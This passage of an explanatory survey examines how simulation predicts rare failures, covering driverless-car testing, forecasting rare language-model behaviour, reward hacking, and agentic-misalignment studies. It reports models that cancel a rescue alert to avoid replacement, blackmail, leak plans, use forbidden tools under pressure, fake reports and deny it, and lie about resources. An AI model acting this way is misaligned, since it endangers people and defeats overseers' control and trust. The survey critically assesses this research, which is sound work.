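The estimate can also go wrong even when the tester has the right distribution. If the car fails below −4 as well as above 4, a tester who samples around 4 will practically never see a value below −4, and will report half the true rate. In theory the method is still unbiased, because *q* gives such values some chance, about 6 in 10 million billion per run. Importance sampling is therefore efficient only for the kinds of failure the tester already suspects.

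The assumed distribution also affects which failure a stress test identifies as most likely. Suppose a car fails when two consecutive disturbances add up to 8. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the most likely cause is two disturbances of 4, which is almost nine million times as likely as an 8 followed by a 0. Under the *t* distribution, an 8 followed by a 0 is about three times as likely as two 4s. If the disturbances actually follow the *t* distribution, engineers who assumed a normal one would protect the car against consecutive moderate disturbances and overlook the single large disturbance that is more likely to make it fail.

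With 300 real measurements, a developer would probably notice the difference, since about four would exceed 4. Developers can easily collect 300 measurements of ordinary braking, but hardly anyone has 300 of a driverless car in heavy smoke. A situation that the assumed distribution omits adds nothing to the estimate.

### Accelerated tests of vehicles

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to greatly reduce the testing a driverless car needed. They surrounded the car with simulated traffic based on recordings of human drivers, and a neural network decided when one of the other vehicles should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Such a network is hard to train because nearly all driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from its training data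 and joined up the rest. In one experiment, they removed over 99% of the time steps.

Feng and colleagues tested a driving model on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic, and in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in traffic made more dangerous. After the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, plain sampling of ordinary traffic needs about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs, while the dangerous traffic needed about 91,000 runs.

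A real car running the Autoware software was then driven on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where plain sampling would have taken more than 20 million on each. Checking these results with 20 million real runs isn't feasible, so confidence in them has to come from the agreement in simulation.

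Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the estimates match, on average, those from their simulated ordinary traffic. They also argue that results in this traffic represent safety on real roads, because they built it from recorded driving. The weighting does not support this second claim. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout but left out the weather, so their crash rates can't be used to estimate the risk of driving in smoke.

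Recorded traffic also contains very few crashes, which makes it a poor guide to how crashes happen. To address this, Henry Liu, Feng, Sun and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). They then adjust the probabilities of different human errors, by no more than a factor of two at a time, and rerun the simulation until its mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics. This is an improvement because the dangerous scenarios are now fitted to some real data. But the data describe everyday crashes, and drivers fleeing a fire may overlook other vehicles much more often.

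To select the vehicle that will misbehave, the test then multiplies how often human drivers make each possible move by how likely that move is to cause a crash. It treats the driverless car's software as a black box, so it estimates the likelihood of a crash with a model of a human driver. This speeds up the discovery of failures that a human driver would share. But the model would not predict, for example, that a driverless car would brake hard for a harmless plume of smoke and be hit by the van behind, so the test might produce that crash little more often than ordinary traffic would.

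Liu and colleagues also propose testing skills separately, as in a driving examination, to get more evidence from each pass than the rule of three allows. They assume that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. A pass on an easy case counts for a wide range of similar cases, and a pass on a hard case for a narrower range. If the car passes every sampled case, they certify the skill at a stated level of confidence. In their example of a vehicle cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The certificate therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the runs don't test, and which may not hold because neural networks can respond very differently to similar inputs. They also leave out cases they consider trivial. This seems unwise, since they cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions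 or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Other recent work aims to produce crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reviews methods such as adjusting a scenario until it ends in a collision, steering a generative model of traffic towards danger, and having a language model write the colliding paths. It also introduces CrashSim, which retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares its generator with a baseline, running each 1,000 times on one-way traffic. It reports collision rates of 20%, 15% and 7.9% for the generator, against 1.7%, 2.9% and 4.5% for the baseline.

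These rates measure how good a generator is at provoking crashes. To turn them into a crash rate for real roads, a tester would need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road and how often the generator produces it. Neither number is easy to obtain when a language model makes up the scenario.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language model developers have a similar problem, because they can test a model on perhaps a thousand prompts before release, but it may then receive billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst behaviour in a large set of prompts from a much smaller one.

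The method relies on variation in how a model responds to the same prompt. The model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and answer it the hundredth time. The share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour is the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Two prompts that both drew a refusal in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, so a developer can learn from these probabilities even if the model never misbehaved.

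The forecast uses extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. For many distributions, the extremes follow a Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). If the Gumbel pattern holds, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

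As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

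Small probabilities also add up when no single prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

In the main tests, the behaviour was giving instructions for making one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt, among 10,000 to 90,000 others, would elicit this behaviour. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

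The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much worse than these shares suggest. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

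Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the danger. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

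The experiment most relevant to emergencies measured propensity, meaning how often a model would choose to gain power, stay online or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. One question was whether to go ahead with changes that would temporarily shut the model down. They were most interested in cases where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. In these cases, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. Their forecasts of the share of system prompts that would push the probability over 50% were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. Jones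 and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

A developer could instead search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in use, and can miss behaviour if it covers the wrong prompts. Adaptive stress testing addresses the first problem by rewarding probable disturbances. But this requires a probability for every disturbance, and for the prompts people will write, developers have no equivalent of the aircraft radar data.

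The researchers had to run the larger set of prompts to check a forecast, so they have checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. They argue that going from there to billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But this requires the line to stay straight over a range nobody has measured, and its slope depends on just ten prompts.

They also assume that the test prompts and those after release come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distribution changes. In an emergency, it could change within an hour. If a wildfire reached a city, thousands of people might ask an assistant which road was still open, and some might give an agent access to their cars or bank accounts to get out faster. A sample of last month's prompts would contain few requests like these, and the ten prompts that determine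 the forecast might include none.

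## How does the stated objective change what the system does?

The tests described so far vary the emergency but keep the system's objective the same. Changing the objective can alter the outcome just as much. In an example with invented numbers, heavy rain has filled a reservoir, and the software that controls the dam's gates has two options. It can release water now, with 2 expected deaths and $400 million of damage in the valley below, or hold the water, with a 2% chance that the dam collapses, kills 500 people and causes $5 billion of damage.

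Holding the water therefore means 10 expected deaths and $100 million of expected damage. A controller that minimises expected deaths releases the water, and one that minimises expected damage holds it. A controller could also minimise the sum of the two, counting each death as a fixed amount of money, *v*. The total is then $400 million + 2*v* for releasing and $100 million + 10*v* for holding. These are equal when *v* is $37.5 million, so the controller releases the water if its designers set *v* above that and holds it if they set *v* below.

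A controller designed to minimise the worst case releases water, provided that the release could not kill anywhere near 500 people. The dam's owner may also have set a hard limit on how much water the gates let through, to protect people downstream. If a release would exceed that limit, the controller holds the water back.

These choices also depend on the simulator's estimate of the chance of collapse. The death-minimiser holds if the estimate is below 0.4%, because 0.4% of 500 deaths is 2. The damage-minimiser releases if the estimate is above 8%, because 8% of $5 billion is $400 million.

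| Objective | 0.1% chance of collapse | 2% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Hold | Release | Release |
| Minimise expected damage | Hold | Hold | Release |
| Weighted sum, $10 million per death | Hold | Hold | Release |
| Weighted sum, $50 million per death | Hold | Release | Release |
| Minimise the worst case | Release | Release | Release |
| Never exceed the release limit | Hold | Hold | Hold |

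At 2%, half the controllers release and half hold. At 10%, only the one with the hard limit holds, and at 0.1%, only the worst-case minimiser releases. A tester who ran only the extreme cases could easily conclude that the objective hardly matters.

One run also reveals little about which objective a controller has. If it holds at 2%, it may be minimising damage, counting each death as $10 million or obeying a hard limit. A run at 10% would show whether it is obeying the hard limit. A run at 5% would distinguish the other two objectives, because a controller minimising damage would still hold, while one counting each death as $10 million would release.

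Even a controller with a good objective can choose badly if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the true chance of collapse is 2% but the simulator's estimate is 0.3%. The death-minimiser then holds the water back, and the expected deaths are 10 instead of 2. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate to an AI system should depend on its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the actions available to it, as well as its values. At the dam, a controller that could also order an evacuation might do so, release the water an hour later, and save nearly everyone.

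### Proxy objectives

The hard limit on releases is a *proxy objective*, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want but can differ from it. The dam's owner wants people downstream to be safe. Smaller releases are safer in ordinary years, so the limit works well then, but it stops working when the dam itself may collapse.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when a learning algorithm optimises a proxy. Their four simulators modelled road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward.

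They sorted the proxies into three types, illustrated here with the dam. A proxy with a *misweighting* error has the right factors in the wrong proportions, such as counting each death as $10 million when the designers would want $50 million. A proxy with an *ontological* error measures the wrong thing, such as the flow through the gates instead of deaths. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area, such as damage in only the nearest town.

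For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these, behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability. The clearest example was a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks merged the car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the stopped car, but its passengers made no progress.

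In the pandemic simulator, the agent saw daily test results and raised or lowered social-distancing rules through five stages. Its proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules much earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But the true reward penalised them for tightening the rules when the public could see few signs of infection. Some health officials would probably prefer this policy, which counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward.

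The same difficulty is sharper in the glucose simulator, where the agent decided every five minutes how much insulin to give. Its proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment from the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after subtracting $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same kind of simulator but reversed the roles, with health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. Each arrangement suits some patients, and running the simulator can't show which is right.

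The abrupt changes are the most troubling result for predicting behaviour. A developer who tested a series of small networks on the ramp would have seen no sign that a larger one would stop the car. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50%, and each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

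More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible also led to higher game scores. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without flying. A bug like this would make a simulated emergency useless for prediction, because the real world has no such bug. The networks were also small and trained for one task each, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed can't be applied to current systems.

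### Why a proxy can fail in an emergency

In most of these cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer would have had good reason to trust the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use this correlation to define reward hacking. They start from a *base policy*, a known way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Stopping cars on the ramp is an example, because it earned less true reward than ordinary driving.

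This definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, and emergencies are usually among them. For example, a limit on a dam's releases may track downstream safety almost perfectly in records of thirty quiet years and still be wrong in a flood.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when a system optimises a proxy:

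true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. *r* is the correlation, and *χ*² measures how far the system's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If *χ*² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If *χ*² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the system may have done worse than the base policy.

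As a remedy, the bound suggests training on the proxy but penalising the system for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the true reward in three simulators. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
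| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, the traffic and glucose systems achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but the pandemic system achieved only about a fifth. These figures are for the best penalty settings, which a designer who can't measure the true reward can't be sure of choosing.

Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in the model's choice of actions. In the glucose simulator, this did not improve on the base policy, because a system can give slightly less insulin at every step, so that each dose looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compared the states the system reached worked better. Similarly, a dam controller that releases slightly too little water every hour could look normal until the reservoir is full.

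Keeping a system close to behaviour that people have already seen may work poorly in an emergency, because the right response may be one that nobody ordinarily takes, such as opening every gate at once.

Language models have a similar problem, since developers often train them on a reward estimated from people's preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes this reward as *αq* + (1 − *α*)*s*, where *q* is how acceptable a response really is, *s* is a feature that people rewarded but that does not make a response acceptable, and *α* is the weight on *q*. Suppose people reward a calm tone, and *α* is 0.5. Calm but wrong flood advice with *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. Correct but alarming advice with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1 earns 0.5, so training pushes the model towards the calm but wrong advice.

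### The drone that nobody simulated

In a widely shared story about a proxy objective, a drone attacks its own operator in a simulation that the US Air Force says it never ran. The story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. The Society's original summary, quoted in Willison (2023), described a "simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final permission. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the human refused permission, the drone attacked the human. In the version that PolitiFact relates, the developers then trained the drone not to kill its operator, and it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

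The story spread quickly on social media and in the press, but on 2 June the Society added a correction to its page. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulation.

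Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. His claim has some merit. If a drone earns reward only for destroying sites, a human who can refuse permission lowers its expected reward, and a penalty for killing the human does not discourage it from destroying the tower. The larger networks on the highway ramp exploited a similar gap in their objective.

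But whoever writes a thought experiment also decides how it ends. For the drone to attack the tower in a simulation, the simulation would have to allow the attack, and the learning algorithm would have to discover that attacking raised the reward. The designers could also reward the drone only for destroying sites the human had approved, so that cutting off the human would cut off the reward. Because no one ran the simulation, the story isn't evidence of how any real system behaves.

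### Whose priorities?

The examples so far assume that the designers know what they want, but after a mass-casualty event, experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to study algorithms for decisions like these. It started from the premise that the usual way of evaluating AI doesn't work for such decisions, because it requires people to agree on the right answers.

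The programme asks whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities. DARPA (2023) assigned the algorithms to two organisations, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research, and the evaluation to another contractor, CACI. Researchers first give medics simulated triage decisions to measure their priorities. In slides from the evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four priorities:

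- *Merit focus* is how far a medic puts patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far a medic favours members of their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far a medic protects themselves when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far a medic looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

The developers then align an algorithm with a chosen set of priorities. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a language model that scores each option on the relevant priorities and a statistical model that turns the scores into a recommendation. Kitware tested its system on synthetic patients from a physiology simulator.

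*ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering such decisions with prompts, gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without a target, the model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When the prompt assigns a high weight to moral desert, the model treats the other person first, even though the patients and their injuries are the same.

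*ALIGN* uses triage scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). The answers carry labels such as "high" or "low" risk aversion, and a model is correct if it picks an answer whose label matches its target. A model told to be cautious and a model told to take risks can therefore give opposite answers to the same scenario and both be correct.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. The aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline on all four priorities, and this held across different language models. Participants then saw decisions from algorithms aligned with them to different degrees and rated their trust in each one.

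Participants trusted the better-aligned algorithms more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. They preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline in 85% of forced choices. But they were choosing between two algorithms, so this doesn't show that they would hand over a decision they could make themselves. Kitware's account also includes an 85% figure, but it is DARPA's target for the share of human decisions delegated to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. The second phase concerns cybersecurity instead of triage.

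The evaluation team also checked whether the measured priorities predicted what people did in a less scripted virtual-reality emergency. They report that the priorities predicted the order in which people treated patients and their evacuation decisions, among other things, but the slides don't show how strongly. This is useful support for the questionnaires, though it compares one simulation with another, and neither involves real casualties.

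British researchers ran related trials in October 2025. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, says participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. This was a sensible precaution, because their answers could otherwise have reflected their feelings about AI more than the decisions. Dstl did not include results in the announcement.

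None of these results shows that aligned algorithms save more lives. If a medic favours members of their own unit, an algorithm that matches them will do the same, and the medic may trust it more for that reason. For prediction, the programme's main lesson is that the same language model can act quite differently in the same emergency when someone changes its priorities.

### One objective at a time

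The dam and triage examples suggest that a simulated emergency predicts only what a system will do with the objective it had in the test. If the dam's owner lowers the value assigned to each death from $50 million to $10 million after the test, the controller will hold the water at a 2% chance of collapse instead of releasing it. A test report that describes the flood in detail but omits this value would be a poor guide to what the controller will do in the next flood.

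This limits what one simulation can establish, but testers can also learn from keeping the emergency fixed and varying the objective. If five of six plausible objectives lead to a release, as they do at a 10% chance of collapse, the prediction doesn't depend much on getting the objective exactly right. If they split evenly, as they do at 2%, the owner knows that the outcome depends on a judgement about lives and money, and can make it before the rain starts. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models, for instance by removing an agent's goal conflict or changing the deadline in a crisis game.

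How easily a tester can check the effect of changing the objective depends on the system. With the dam controller, the tester changes one number and runs the simulated flood again. A system trained by reinforcement learning needs retraining, and the new version may differ for reasons unrelated to the objective. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, one training method had a median score of −1.34 across five runs that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.6. A tester who retrained once under each objective could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the objective, so each objective needs several training runs.

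A tester can easily rewrite a language model's instruction without changing the model itself. But the instruction is only part of the objective, because the model also has priorities from its training. In the example of the thief, the model had no target at first and still ranked the patients by the severity of their injuries. A tester who varies only the written instruction will learn how the model responds to different instructions, but may not learn what it does when an emergency raises a question that the instruction doesn't cover.

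## What have simulated emergencies shown about language-model agents?

In the best-known simulated emergency for language-model agents, an executive called Kyle is stuck in a server room with little oxygen left. An automatic alert to the emergency services must first pass through an AI agent that monitors the company's alerts and can cancel any it classifies as unimportant. Kyle will be saved if the agent leaves the alert alone, but the agent has information that he plans to replace it.

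Anthropic's researchers published this scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), along with a version of the blackmail test and a third test in which a competitor asks the agent for confidential plans. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. Salib reports in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) that the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average.

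Individual models varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In the test with the competitor, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked them 99% or 100% of the time. Because rates can change as much as they did between Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, these 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 would cancel the alert or leak the plans.

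### Goals, threats and instructions

Anthropic's researchers also varied the scenarios to find out what triggered the behaviour. In control runs that gave the models no reason to misbehave, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, in one sample out of a hundred.

A conflict of goals was enough to produce leaks. The agent had a goal, such as promoting American industry, and its company then took a direction that conflicted with it. The researchers made clear that nobody would replace or punish the agent for refusing the competitor's request, and that leaking would not improve its position. All 16 models still leaked the plans in at least some runs.

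The researchers then tried the threat of replacement without the conflict. They gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that a better-performing model with the same goals would take its place. Salib says that the rates of blackmail, leaking and cancelled alerts were high under these conditions too. But the researchers may not have removed the conflict as far as the models were concerned. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it had no way to verify Kyle's claim about the new model's priorities. (A model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its action, as Salib also points out.)

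The instructions matter because an earlier experiment told models to pursue their goal at all costs, and critics objected that this nudged them into the role of a villain. Anthropic's prompts stated a goal without ranking it above anything else. One asked for "practical results and business success", which a manager might well write without expecting harm.

These comparisons are the most useful part of the study for prediction. The researchers changed one feature and kept the rest of the simulated company much the same, so they have good evidence that a goal conflict or a threat can trigger the behaviour in that company. They have much less evidence about other companies and emergencies. Chen and colleagues, who generated thousands of scenarios for their own benchmark, criticise Anthropic's study for relying on a small set written by hand.

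### Pressure that builds up

An agent that follows the rules at the start of an emergency may break them as the emergency gets worse. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PropensityBench* by raising the pressure in steps. They gave an agent a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. They told the agent not to use the harmful tool and described the damage it would do.

Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so trying different inputs won't help. It then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or has received all twelve messages without using it.

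The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money and threats to the agent's survival, to make 5,874 tasks. The tasks concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and agents that copy themselves or gather resources. The tools are imitations, so nothing dangerous happens, and the researchers can measure how likely a model would be to use a dangerous capability it doesn't yet have.

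Sehwag and colleagues found that models chose the harmful tool much more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest among the models the paper highlights. They also found a large gap between what the models said about safety policies and what the models did.

The scores depend on how long the pressure lasts. If an agent has a 5% chance of giving in after each message, it will give in at some point in 46% of runs with twelve messages and 71% of runs with twenty-four. To predict how the agent would behave in a real crisis, a developer has to know how many times somebody would press it, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

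The comparison between tool names is easier to interpret. In one case, the researchers changed a harmful tool's name from one about forcing an escalation of privileges to one about enabling direct access to logs. The tool's function and the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. Across the benchmark, harmless-sounding names like this raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, which is strong evidence that the model responded partly to labels. A tester who gives dangerous tools alarming names will therefore make the agent look safer than it would be with the names software engineers normally choose.

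*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) increased the pressure through events instead of messages. An agent prepared a company's annual reports from its financial records. The prompt warned that the agent would be dismissed after consecutive losses, and the researchers made sure it knew that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

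The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large Qwen3 model five times each. In all 20 runs, the agents wrote accurate reports in both profitable years. They faked a profit in 7 of the 20 runs in the first year of losses, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. In many of these runs they also overwrote the raw records. When the researchers later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied them, even after seeing the evidence.

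The accurate reports from the profitable years rule out incompetence. But each model had only five runs, so when a model fakes the report in four of them, its true rate of faking could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The rise from 7 to 14 is also weaker evidence of growing pressure than it looks, because an agent that has faked one report may keep faking them.

### Asking for a hidden answer

Lu and colleagues also built a larger test, SurvivalBench, which presents a single choice instead of a sequence of events. In one case, an AI system that allocates medical resources learns that a more efficient competitor has entered the market. It can either accept the competition, which would probably lead to its own shutdown, or secretly alter the competitor's test results. A language model wrote 1,000 such cases by combining 20 fields of work, 10 roles and 5 kinds of crisis, and people checked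 them all. The researchers gave each case to 20 models three times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

Each model had to answer twice. It first gave the thoughts and choice it would show to users, then the "inner" thoughts and choice that would guide its real action and stay hidden from everyone. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Harmful choice, shown to users | Harmful choice, "inner" | Refused to answer |
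|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Lu and colleagues interpret the gap between the two answers as a sign that models hide risky inclinations. A simpler explanation is that the models are told to give a public answer and a secret one, and they produce the contrast the prompt seems to call for. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fits the researchers' interpretation badly, since it made the harmful choice far more often in public than in private. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

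Their own later experiments suggest that how dangerous a model looks in the same emergencies depends heavily on the format and wording of the prompt. When they asked three small models for one answer instead of two, Llama-3.1-8B made the harmful choice 4.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% for its "inner" answer in the main test. Qwen3-8B's rate was 8.2%, compared with 25.8%. When they then added a short passage saying that fulfilling the mission mattered most and that a model that had been shut down would be useless, Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 46.4%.

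Lu and colleagues also report that risky behaviour remained about as common when they removed the list of choices from the prompt. This weakens the objection that they suggested the behaviour to the models, but it does not address the effect of the "inner thoughts" instruction.

Refusals are hard to score because a tester can't tell whether one is safe without knowing the agent's job. GPT-oss-120B almost never made a harmful choice because it almost never answered. If the agent in Kyle's company refused to act, the alert would go through and he would live, but people would die if an agent that dispatches ambulances refused to act.

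The results are also mixed on whether more capable models are more dangerous. Lu and colleagues say that stronger models within a family tend to make the harmful choice more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the largest Llama model did so less often than the two smaller ones. Sehwag and colleagues found that capability and the propensity for harmful behavior were largely unrelated in their benchmark.

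### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days instead of testing single decisions. Agents could move between more than 40 places, earn and send credits, propose laws and vote on them. An agent died if the others voted to remove it or if it ran out of energy, so every town faced a slow emergency of scarcity. The software can also stage sudden shocks such as infrastructure failures, but the published comparison varied only the models.

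The towns' rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for punching each other, stealing credits and burning buildings. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly until the town died out | A few proposals |
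| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily for all 15 days | Moderate activity |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few | No votes |
| All four | 3 of 10 | Rose rapidly, then levelled off | The most active, with frequent disagreement |

All the GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't coordinate, though a count of crimes would have made the model look like one of the safer ones. The Claude town also looks less impressive on closer inspection. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which agents in that town lied about their resources, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent faked an emergency by telling others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when it still had some.

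The mixed town shows why a clean record in one setting can't support a claim that a failure won't occur. Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. For Grok agents, crimes fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. This is plausible, but two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the third committed three. Since agents running the same model in the same town differed this much, chance or assigned roles may also explain some of the difference between towns.

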